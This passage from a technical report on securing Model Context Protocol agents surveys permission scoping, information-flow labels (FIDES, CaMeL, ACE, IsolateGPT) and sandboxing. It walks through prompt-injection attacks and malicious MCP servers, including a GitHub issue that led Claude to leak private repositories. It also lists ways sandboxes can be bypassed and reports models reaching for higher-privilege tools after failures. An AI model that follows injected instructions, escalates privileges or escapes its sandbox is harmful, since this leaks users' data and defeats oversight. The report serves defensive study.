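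The change to client registration also doesn't prove which program on the user's computer is waiting for the authorization code. A document at a company's web address proves only that the client's identity belongs to whoever controls that address. A malicious local program can present a legitimate client's document, and the user will see the familiar name on the consent page.

The Agentic AI Foundation says the July changes introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts. This is mostly reassuring, since OAuth's designers have had years to study these attacks. It also means developers of older servers had little excuse for omitting the protections. Dhamsania thinks servers built in MCP's first year probably rely on outdated assumptions. This is plausible, but Dhamsania does not say how many do.

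Authorization is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) recommends that HTTP implementations follow its rules and that local stdio servers not follow them. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, reports that this is still the case in the July 2026 version. A local server takes its credentials from its environment, meaning settings the host or user supplies at startup. If those settings contain a powerful, long-lived token, the authorization rules do not limit the token's permissions.

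### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how broad access can let public text cause a leak of private data. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using an account with a public repository (a project's files and their history) and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing a prompt injection.

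They then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues. The model read the malicious issue, followed its instructions to read the private repositories and published what it found in a pull request on the public repository. The leak included the name of a private project, the account holder's plan to move to South America and their salary. Claude Desktop asks users to approve each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow".

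The NSA attributes this leak to blanket access, which it says let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private data into public repositories. It is right about the access, but the tools were neither malicious nor compromised. GitHub's server worked as intended, and Invariant states that the server's code contained no flaw. The attacker only had to file an issue, which any stranger could do.

Limiting access to one repository would have prevented the leak. According to GitHub's documentation, a classic token can reach every repository that its owner can, but a user can restrict a fine-grained token to selected repositories and operations. The request in Invariant's test required only permission to read issues in the game's repository. With a token limited to that, the model might still have followed the malicious issue, but GitHub's API would have blocked it from reading the private repositories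 or creating the pull request.

If the same token had allowed pull requests, the private repositories would still have been safe, but the model could have made unwanted changes to the game's code. It could also have published text from elsewhere in the conversation, including private emails if the user had connected a mail server.

Users cannot use GitHub's fine-grained tokens to contribute to public repositories where they are not members, or to work across several organisations at once. Open-source volunteers, who routinely read text from strangers, may then need a classic token that also reaches their private work. GitHub says it intends to close these gaps. It also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens, so creating one by hand for every task would become impractical.

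Invariant suggested a different limit, enforced by software it was selling. The agent could use any repository, but only one per session. After the model read the game's issues, the rule would block its request to open a private repository. This avoids creating a new token each time, but it also prevents legitimate work that involves two projects.

GitHub has since added other protections. Its optional "lockdown mode" hides issues and comments in public repositories if their authors lack permission to change the code. This would have kept Invariant's malicious issue from the model, but it would also hide ordinary bug reports filed by the public. The server now removes invisible text by default, which does not help when an attacker writes the instructions in visible text. GitHub (2025) also introduced a scan for passwords and similar secrets in tool calls involving public repositories, but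 the scan would not catch private information such as a salary.

### When the model chooses among privileges

An agent may have both a narrow tool and a broad one that can do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools models chose in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, all able to complete the task. The researchers made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary problems such as connection errors, and gave the model up to five turns.

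Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios even though there was a narrower one they hadn't tried. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Newer models may do better.

GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in another 48 after one or two narrower tools had failed. This is a security concern because an attacker who can make a narrow tool fail might push the agent towards a broad one. Some of those choices might still seem reasonable to a person, since two tools had already failed and the third might fail too.

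Yang and colleagues found that prompt instructions gave only limited protection after failures. Training models to choose narrower tools substantially reduced unnecessary use of privilege. Both measures still leave the decision to the model. If the task never needs the broad tool, the user or host can remove it and narrow the token, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model's choice.

### Why permissions are hard to narrow

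It is hard to predict which permissions a task will need. Arranging a conference trip might involve reading an invitation, checking a calendar, finding a passport number in a file and paying for a flight. Few users could list those permissions in advance. If the host asks for each one as it is needed, the extra prompts add to approval fatigue. If it asks for all of them at the start, the agent has access to payments while it is still reading email.

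The Model Context Protocol maintainers warn that users may abandon a consent page with too many scopes, but they also list bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts as a common mistake. Users may grant too much access even when narrower choices exist, as many Claude Code users did when they allowed any Python program to run without a prompt. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people will apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use, and separate tokens for every task are not easy to use today.

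A host could ask a model to propose the permissions for each task. Setting them from the user's request alone, before the model reads any email or web page, would be safest because injected instructions could otherwise lead the model to propose broader permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors similarly recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges. They go much further by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. That would prevent most of the harm described here, but would also rule out an assistant that reads the user's mail.

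Even well-chosen permissions can be dangerous together. A developer may need an agent to read test data in a private repository and fix a bug in a public one. Each permission is narrow and necessary, but together they are enough to repeat the leak in Invariant's demonstration. A token's scopes can limit which repository the agent may read and which it may change, but they cannot stop it from copying text from one to the other.

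## Data-flow control: limiting what untrusted text can cause

An agent can leak private data even when every server stays within its permissions. As in the earlier password-reset example, an instruction hidden in a weather report can lead the model to copy a private email into its next weather request. No access check fails, because the agent has permission to read mail and to ask about the weather. Each check covers one call to one server, so none of them detects private text moving from the mail server to the weather server.

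Sandboxes have the same gap. If a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

### The dangerous combination

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the now common name "lethal trifecta" to the conditions for such leaks, which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He warned against combining them. A mail server can supply all three by itself, because it holds private email, delivers text from strangers, and sends messages.

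Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Under this rule, an assistant that reads strangers' emails could draft replies but not send them by itself.

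The rule is easy to apply but coarse. It rules out a fully automatic mail assistant, even one that would only reply to the sender. It can also be too lenient. An agent that reads web pages and can post publicly might publish an attacker's text under the user's name without accessing private data, yet the diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, labels every overlap of two properties "Safe".

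Both Willison's warning and Meta's rule concern what an agent could do over a whole session. Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks which data may have contributed to each call.

### Labels and the check before a call

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of information-flow control for ordinary programs in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). In their design, the host labels every piece of data, works out labels for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before each tool call.

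A label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an attacker could have influenced the data. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read it. When data *x* and *y* are combined into *z*, the labels combine as follows:

- integrity(*z*) = T only if *x* and *y* are both T; otherwise it is U
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

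If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The summary's label is the join of the two documents' labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. Thus T ⊑ U, and a set of readers is more restrictive than a larger set that contains it.

Language models make this harder because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced an output. The safe choice is to give each output the join of all the labels in the context. A single untrusted email then makes all of the model's later outputs untrusted.

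Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the condition for allowing a call. The decision to call a tool *f* has a label ℓ, and its arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The policy sets a maximum label for each of them, π_f for the decision and π₁ to πₙ for the arguments. The host allows the call only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*.

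According to Kolluri and colleagues, two policies are enough in most practical cases:

- **Trusted action.** The model chose the call, and any arguments that matter, in a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow.** Everyone who will receive the data may already read it: recipients ⊆ readers(data).

Actions with serious consequences, such as payments, must satisfy the trusted-action policy. Tools that send data out can satisfy either policy. This lets a user share a private document with someone new if the context contained no untrusted text when the model chose the call. The host always allows calls it treats as harmless, such as searching the mailbox.

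### The mail and weather example with labels

Suppose the host treats the user's request as trusted and readable by anyone, and treats all emails and weather reports as untrusted. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the weather report contains the same hidden instruction to send out the newest password-reset email.

| Event | Context label afterwards | Host's decision |
|---|---|---|
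| The user asks about the weather | Trusted; anyone may read | None needed |
| The model calls `weather_current` with "San Francisco" | Trusted; anyone may read | Allowed, because the context is trusted |
| The report arrives with the hidden instruction | Untrusted; anyone may read | None needed |
| The misled model searches the mailbox | Untrusted; anyone may read | Allowed, because searching sends nothing to an outsider |
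| A reset email from the user's bank arrives | Untrusted; only the user and the bank may read | None needed |
| The model calls `weather_current` with the email's text as the location | Unchanged | Blocked |

The last call fails both policies. The context is untrusted, so the call is not a trusted action. The recipient is the weather server's author, who is not in the set {user, bank}, so the flow is not permitted. The host can refuse the call or ask the user. This is an enforced control because it works even if the attacker has completely deceived the model.

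But the same check would block a harmless request. If the user now asks about the weather in Oakland, the model's next call inherits the label of everything in its context, including the bank's email, even though "Oakland" reveals nothing about that email. Designers have therefore looked for ways to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the calls.

### Separate execution for each app: IsolateGPT

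*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) assumes that third-party apps, which correspond to servers in MCP, may be malicious. It gives each app its own process, language model instance and memory, so a weather app's description never enters the context of the model that handles mail. A central hub passes the user's request to the right app and carries messages between apps. The hub drops messages in the wrong format and asks the user to approve the rest, unless the user has set a standing permission. It adds a warning if an exchange doesn't fit its plan for the task.

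Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks, of which 20.2% succeeded on a comparison system without isolation. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, and the rest failed without reaching one. The researchers measured how often the warning appeared, but not how often people heeded it. Anthropic's testers rarely rejected dangerous commands, so this protection may be much weaker than it appears.

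Isolation also doesn't protect an app from the text it reads. A hostile email can still take over the mail app's model and make it misuse the mail tools. Wu and colleagues put this attack outside their scope.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) found two further gaps in IsolateGPT. The planner reads the descriptions of all the apps together, so a malicious ride-hailing app's description could make the planner leave out a competitor. A model in the hub also reads what the apps return, and a malicious app used this to make the hub report an inflated fare for a competing app. Wu and colleagues had reported that IsolateGPT resisted a similar attack on fares.

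### Planning before reading any app's text: ACE

ACE, which stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, was Li and colleagues' answer. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A planner that sees only the user's request writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program calls imaginary apps, such as a document loader and a text summariser.
2. A second planner matches each imaginary app to an installed one. It considers one pair at a time, so an app's description cannot persuade it to reject a competitor.
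3. A checker analyses the whole program before anything runs, and rejects it if data could flow where the labels forbid. For example, it rejects a plan to pass bank details to an email app that has clearance only for personal data.
4. The program runs with each app in its own container. What an app returns is handled as a number or a piece of text, and never enters a planner's context.

None of the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of malicious tool results, made ACE call an attacker's app. This follows almost directly from the design, because the models that choose calls never read tool results. ACE's task completion rate is more informative. It was 75.2% with the best pair of models, and between 47.2% and 67.8% when one model did both kinds of planning. With the best pair, most failures occurred when ACE matched imaginary apps to real ones.

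ACE also defends against poisoned tool descriptions. For example, the false rule that redirected the contract would not affect ACE's first planner, which never reads it. But a malicious app could still describe itself as a mail tool, be chosen as the match and receive the user's letters, if its clearance allowed it.

### A program with tracked values: CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It extends Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans without ever seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads it.

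As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, describes the design, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python, and an interpreter runs it. If the program needs something from an email, such as a date, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their tags.

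Without the tags, separating the two models would protect the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. Suppose the user says, "Send the report to the address in Ben's last message." The program will always call the mail tool, as intended, but a forged message could supply the attacker's address. A policy that checks the tags can block an address that came from an unverified email.

### Labels checked at every step: FIDES

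FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses each call after the previous result. If a result has a more restrictive label than the context, the host stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then do several things with the variable:

- It can pass the variable to another tool unread. To send someone a summary of three emails, for example, it has a quarantined model write the summary and forwards the result.
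- It can have the quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer as safe, because one bit cannot contain an injected instruction.
- It can open the variable and read everything. The context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts later calls.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With label checks, the benchmark counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real breach.

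The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues describe the loss as "modest", which is hard to reconcile with the results for banking and Slack. Hiding data in variables recovers much of the loss from simple label checks, except in travel. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so current ones may lose less.

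The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, is that data does not flow directly to places the labels forbid. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If the assistant checks the weather in Boston only when an email mentions a job interview there, the weather server's author learns something about the email without receiving any of its text. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks would mean blocking almost every outgoing call once the agent had read private data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that attackers can make these leaks efficient, and offers a stronger, probabilistic guarantee.

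### What each design trusts

| Design | What may be malicious | What the design guarantees | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Apps, and the content they read | Apps exchange data only through the hub, under the user's permissions | No loss of function in tests; under 30% extra running time for about three-quarters of queries |
| ACE | Apps, including their descriptions and results | No app's text changes the order of steps; plans that break the labels do not run | 75.2% of tasks completed at best |
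| CaMeL | Data that honest tools return | Untrusted data does not change the program; each call satisfies a policy on its values | Up to 30% fewer tasks completed (a joint figure for CaMeL and FIDES) |
| FIDES | Data that honest tools return | Each call satisfies a policy on the labels of its context and arguments | As for CaMeL; larger in some settings |

The joint figure comes from Kolluri and colleagues, who also state that both systems treat the tools as trusted and that tool poisoning is out of scope. These limits matter for third-party servers. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so the false rule in the weather tool's description would leave the context trusted. If the model then addressed the contract to the attacker, the host would treat the call as a trusted action and allow it.

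If the host instead labeled third-party descriptions as untrusted, the context would be untrusted from the start, because the model reads them before the user asks for anything. The user would then have to approve every payment and every new recipient. ACE avoids this by planning without the descriptions.

### Tasks whose plan depends on untrusted data

An agent cannot plan some requests in advance. For example, "Pay the bill in this file" and "do the tasks on my to-do list" both require the agent to act on text that someone else may have written. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as this kind, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on tool results.

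Yes-or-no questions reduce an attacker's influence but don't eliminate it. Someone who emails a fake meeting request can get the answer "yes" and also supply the date and the guests. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with all its branches before the agent reads the screen, and a quarantined model's observations then determine which branch runs. A misleading screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch, so a verifier can abort the run. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) is more permissive and lets a secondary agent use tools even after reading untrusted data, within the limits that the labels set.

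Prudentia, an agent by Kolluri and colleagues, is built on FIDES and is given the policies in advance, so it can look for a plan that satisfies them. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If a benign email lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

They also argue that earlier studies overstated how much these defences hinder agents. Those studies compared a protected agent that received no human help with an unprotected agent whose actions were all allowed. But an unprotected agent should ask a human before each consequential action. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues found that the basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks without asking, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

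This is a good argument where hosts do ask for approval. It is weaker for the many users who have turned the prompts off, because they would notice only the lost tasks. The study also assumed that people would reject any call caused by an attack. Endorsement makes a mistake more harmful, since a user who vouches for an email with a hidden instruction also allows the calls that follow from it.

Data-flow control is still worthwhile with the newest models, even though they rarely followed poisoned descriptions in tests. Those tests used fixed attacks, and *Language-Based Agent Control* cites GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, which consistently got around GPT-5.5's defences. A label check doesn't become weaker as attackers improve their wording, so it is most valuable where a single successful attack would be very harmful.

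### Labels that spread until everything is restricted

Labels only become more restrictive as data mixes. After a morning's work, an assistant's context may contain emails from twenty people, and the user may be the only person allowed to read anything derived from all of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for what happens when every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking them becomes pointless.

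The most reliable remedy is to label smaller pieces of data. FIDES can mark an email's body as untrusted and the fields an attacker cannot forge as trusted, and its variables keep the restricted parts out of the model's context. This preserves the guarantee only until the model has to read the restricted text itself.

Other proposals give up some certainty by partly replacing firm rules with estimates, which an attacker can try to fool. Costa and colleagues discuss a method that looks for a smaller set of messages that would have produced a similar answer, and labels the answer according to those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests "soft" labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each source. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines strict tracking with a model's judgement in a system called FLOWSEAL, which first lists every private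 record that could have influenced a message. A checker then compares the message with those records to detect paraphrases and coded references as well as copied text.

### Who writes the labels and policies

In May 2026, Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the system treats a tool with no label as trusted and public. If a developer connects the weather server and forgets to label it, an injected weather report will count as trusted. This default is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Microsoft has asked users whether it should adopt a stricter setting.

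Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second deployment, which carries labels in MCP's own messages. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that enforces policies based on these labels. With it on, an agent that had read a malicious public issue and a private repository could no longer post publicly by itself, which would have stopped the leak in Invariant's GitHub demonstration. The same restriction would interrupt a developer who had a legitimate reason to use both repositories. Outsiders' text can also end up in a private repository and would then count as trusted, for example when an employee pastes in a customer's complaint.

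Labels from a server are reliable only if the server's author is honest. A malicious weather server could mark its own reports as trusted. Microsoft also suggests deriving policies from MCP's tool annotations, so that the host always allows a tool marked as read-only and closed to the outside world. The weather server could falsely mark its tools this way too. The host or a user-controlled gateway therefore has to assign the labels for any server the user has no reason to trust.

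Microsoft has published an experimental gateway that can do this, but for each tool somebody has to supply a description of its output format, a function that works out the labels of its results, and a policy. That is feasible for a company with a dozen approved servers, but unrealistic for a person choosing among thousands. ACE puts even more of the work on users, who have to label every source of information and the sensitivity of each request. If they miss a label, the checker will not detect the leak.

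Designers reply that software can infer many of the labels. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, and used three generic policies for all of AgentDojo. They acknowledge that the inferred label is too strict if the email has been shared more widely. They also mention that a document could be marked as trusted if a prompt-injection classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantee.

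### False content that breaks no rule

Information-flow control governs where data goes and what it can influence, but it does not establish whether the data is true. For example, a false weather forecast would still reach the user even with every label correct.

The quarantined model can also be deceived. In Costa and colleagues' example, an email instructs it to write an empty summary. The planner then sends the empty summary to the right person, as the user asked, without violating any policy. The host could require the text of a message to be trusted as well, but then the agent could never forward a summary of a stranger's email without asking the user.

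An agent can also make a serious mistake without any attacker. One AgentDojo task asks it to change the user's password if a transaction looks suspicious. FIDES hid the untrusted subject lines from the model, which saw only amounts and dates. The model decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The label checks permitted this and the benchmark counted it as a success, even though the model had guessed that the payment was suspicious. Kolluri and colleagues argue that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a safeguard against a model that misunderstands its task.

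## Sandboxing: limiting what server code can do

Data-flow labels apply only to data that passes through the host, but a local server can do harm without sending anything through it. Such a server is a program that normally runs with the user's own permissions, and its code can start running before the client asks for a list of tools. Limiting what that code can do requires a sandbox.

### The fake crypto-exchange servers

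In late November 2026, the security company Apiiro described two malicious MCP servers on GitHub. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the servers posed as helpers for Lighter and Aster, two crypto exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. To run one, a user had to copy it from GitHub and add it to the configuration of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

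Apiiro tested the attack on an isolated Windows machine. As soon as the agent started the server, hidden code ran in the background. It installed the software it depended on and, about 18 seconds in, downloaded an encrypted program and loaded it into memory. A second program then appeared on disk, disguised as part of Microsoft's Edge browser, and changed a Windows setting so it would keep running.

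The first program steals data, targeting about 200 browsers, crypto wallets and other applications, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). The second monitors the clipboard and replaces any crypto address the user copies with one of the attackers' own.

All this began before the agent's first tool call, so asking the user to approve the call would have been too late. The attack required only that the user run the server, with no prompt injection or flaw in the agent.

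The attackers' 23 addresses had received about $49,900, with the first payments arriving in February. Nobody has published the number of victims. The total covers the whole operation, which had 36 live repositories when Apiiro reported it. Most of these were trading bots, wallet tools and similar software, so the MCP servers' share of the money is unknown.

The attackers reached users by manipulating GitHub's search. One of their repositories came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried, and 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that starred, copied or posted on the repositories it measured looked fake. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by 26 November, but ThreatRoundup reports that new ones were still appearing two days later. Other attackers have used the same disguise. *AgentBaiting*, by the security vendor Island, counts more than 800 malicious repositories that posed as AI skills or MCP servers,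 in a wave that peaked in April 2026.

### What each layer would have stopped

**Process isolation** is the most basic layer. An operating system gives every program its own memory, so the fake server could not simply overwrite the host's. This gave little protection because the server and host ran under the same user account, which largely determines which files a program can open. Running the server under a separate account with fewer rights is much stronger. Microsoft's *Making Windows the trustworthy OS for agents* (2026) describes "session isolation", which gives an agent its own account, desktop and clipboard. If the fake server had run in such a session, its second program should have altered only the agent's clipboard, leaving the addresses the user copied unchanged.

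**File-system limits** specify which paths a program may read and write. Confining the fake server to its own folder would have kept the stealer away from saved passwords and wallet files, and would have stopped the clipboard program from being saved where it was. But many sandboxes restrict writing more tightly than reading. Anthropic says the sandbox that Claude Code offers for shell commands lets them read almost the whole computer by default, including files that contain credentials. A server under the same rule could still have collected the user's passwords. File rules alone may also not cover the Windows registry, the system database that holds the kind of setting the clipboard program changed.

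**System-call filters** restrict the requests a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. These requests, called system calls, include opening a file and starting another program. A filter such as Linux's seccomp can refuse whole categories of them. The malware ran on Windows, so seccomp would not have applied, but a similar filter could have stopped the server from starting the hidden second process in which it loaded the stealer. It would have protected passwords much less effectively, because a program opens a password file with the same system call as its own settings file, and seccomp cannot check the file's name. These filters are most useful for stopping programs from bypassing the other layers.

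**Containers and virtual machines** give a program a separate environment. A container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so malicious code has to break through the virtualisation layer to get out. In either one, the stealer would have found no browser profiles or wallets unless the user had shared those folders with it. It could still have taken any passwords or tokens the user had passed in. The Windows malware might not have worked at all in a Linux container.

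**Outgoing network rules** would probably have helped the most in this case. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a command has no direct connection to the network and has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed ones. The fake servers downloaded the stealer from the attackers' own domains, so a list containing only the exchange's address would have blocked the download. If the stealer had arrived some other way, the same rule would have stopped it from sending passwords to the attackers.

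The list would have had to be narrow, because in 29 of the 36 repositories the code could fall back on addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites. A rule that allowed all of Cloudflare would have let those connections through. Network rules also don't stop malicious code that is already in the download and needs no connection of its own, such as a clipboard program that relies on the victim to send the money.

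### A sample policy for two servers

For the three-server assistant, the file server and the local version of the weather server could have these limits:

| Resource | File server | Weather server |
|---|---|---|
| Files it may read | Its own program files and the documents folder | Its own program files |
| Files it may write | The documents folder, except scripts and settings that other programs use | A temporary folder, emptied when the server stops |
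| Outgoing connections | None | The weather service's address, through a proxy |
| Incoming connections | None | None |
| Starting other programs | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Credentials | None | A key for the weather service |
| Clipboard and screen | No access | No access |

The file server can read private documents but cannot send them out. The weather server can send data out, but the only private data it can read is any that the model puts in the location field.

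The two servers need separate sandboxes. A shared one would have to allow access to both the documents folder and the weather service's address, and either server could then try to send the documents out through that service.

The ban on incoming connections is easy to follow, because the Model Context Protocol maintainers already recommend stdio for local servers, partly so that only the client can reach them. The ban on other connections would stop the `npx` launch command shown earlier from downloading the package, so the user would have to install the server beforehand, in a step with its own network access.

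### What hosts and operating systems ship in 2026

Few products apply anything like this policy without extra work.

| Product | What its sandbox covers | On by default? | Covers local MCP servers? | Works directly on Windows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands | No | No | No |
| Codex | Shell commands | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visual Studio Code (VS Code) | Local servers that the user selects | No | Yes | No |
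| Windows on-device agent registry | Servers registered with it | Yes, but still a prerelease | Yes | Yes |

None of the built-in sandboxes in the first three rows would have contained a fake crypto server running directly on Windows, because the first two do not apply to servers and the third does not work on Windows. Windows' own registry would have helped only if the server had been registered with it, but the attackers told users to edit the agent's configuration instead.

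Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and any programs they start, but local MCP servers run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

Codex is stricter about commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that by default, commands have no network access and can write only to the active project and temporary folders. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the chosen policy. But OpenAI's *Permissions* says that MCP servers "use their own controls". One such control is a prompt that always appears before a call to a tool the server has labelled as destructive, although a malicious author can leave the label off.

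A practical reason to leave servers out of the sandbox is that many of them exist to connect to outside services. Leaving them out means assuming that any server the user has configured is benign.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes how to confine servers as well, by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's "sandbox runtime", which is still a research preview. The servers then share one boundary with the host. That boundary has to let Claude Code write to the project and to its own settings, and connect to Anthropic, so a malicious server inside it could read or change the project. The server might also alter the settings so that new code runs outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts, a risk that Anthropic describes for sandboxed sessions in general. The same runtime can wrap a single server, which is closer to the sample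 policy, but the user has to write the rules.

VS Code added sandboxing for individual servers in March 2026, according to awesome-ai-radar's *VS Code 1.112 Ships MCP Server Sandboxing and Expanded Agent Autonomy*. Users can list the folders a server may write to, the folders it may not read and the domains it may contact. These settings cover most of the file and network rows in the sample policy. The sandbox works only on macOS and Linux, and only with one of the configuration formats that VS Code accepts.

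Turning on the sandbox also removes a protection. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* states that VS Code then approves the server's tool calls automatically, "because the server runs in a controlled environment". That reasoning holds for damage to the user's computer, but not for data that the model sends to the server. If an injected instruction led the model to put a private email in the weather server's location field, the sandbox would permit the request and the user would see no prompt. A sandboxed mail server could likewise send a message without the user's confirmation. Microsoft would do better to let users keep the prompts when they turn on the sandbox.

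Windows has two newer mechanisms. According to Microsoft, the on-device registry that agents use to find servers keeps those servers in a separate environment by default, with access only to approved resources. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a toolkit that lets developers specify what an agent may reach and has Windows enforce those limits. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that MXC appeared as a preview in June 2026 and was generally available by early October. GitHub's Copilot CLI uses it to confine model-generated code. MXC has no effect on an agent until the agent's developers adopt it.

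An analyst quoted in Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* wrote during the preview that the containers' containment was "not yet a security boundary". General availability alone doesn't show that it has become one.

### Documented ways out

The makers of these sandboxes describe several ways in which code can get around the limits. Most of them are exceptions or settings, and need no flaw in the operating system:

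- **Retrying outside.** If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to run it again without one. Normally the user or the classifier has to agree. But if an existing allow-rule matches the command, the retry runs with full access and no prompt. Many Claude Code users have rules that allow any Python program, which could make the sandbox easy to leave. A "strict" setting turns the retry off.
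- **Asking a more powerful program.** Docker, which manages containers, accepts requests through a local channel called a socket. A sandboxed program with access to that socket can effectively control the whole machine.
- **Leaving code for later.** A program that may write to a project can change a script that the user later runs outside the sandbox. Both companies protect some sensitive files, including the agent's own settings, but they cannot identify every script that someone might run.
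- **Disguising the destination.** Claude Code's proxy relies on the name that a program gives for its destination and does not normally inspect encrypted traffic. A program might name an allowed site while actually communicating with another one behind the same provider, a trick called domain fronting. In a related attack, DNS rebinding, an attacker changes the address behind a name after a check has approved it. OpenAI says that its own check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

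Some past gaps came from the order in which settings applied. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a file in a project could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after the user had turned it off in their own settings. Someone who downloaded a stranger's project could therefore have lost this protection without changing any settings themselves.

Microsoft also warns that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and gives this as a reason for developing "micro-VMs", small virtual machines with a stronger boundary than process isolation. The warning matters most for sandboxes that hold an agent, because a capable model can look for a weakness and adapt, while a malicious server can try only what its author wrote unless it also calls a model.

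### What a sandbox cannot control

A sandbox on the user's machine has no effect on a remote server's code. The hosted weather server's author can store, analyse and sell every request. Network rules can stop the host from contacting unapproved servers, but they cannot limit what an approved server does with the data it receives.

A sandbox also doesn't inspect the text that a server returns, so a hidden instruction in a forecast would still reach the model. Restricting what a misled model can do requires the permission limits and data-flow checks described in the previous two sections.

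The hardest server to sandbox is one that does harm through the one channel it needs. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* describes a package that imitated a mail server from the email company Postmark. The attacker took the real code, added a line that secretly copied emails to himself, and published it on npm under the same name.

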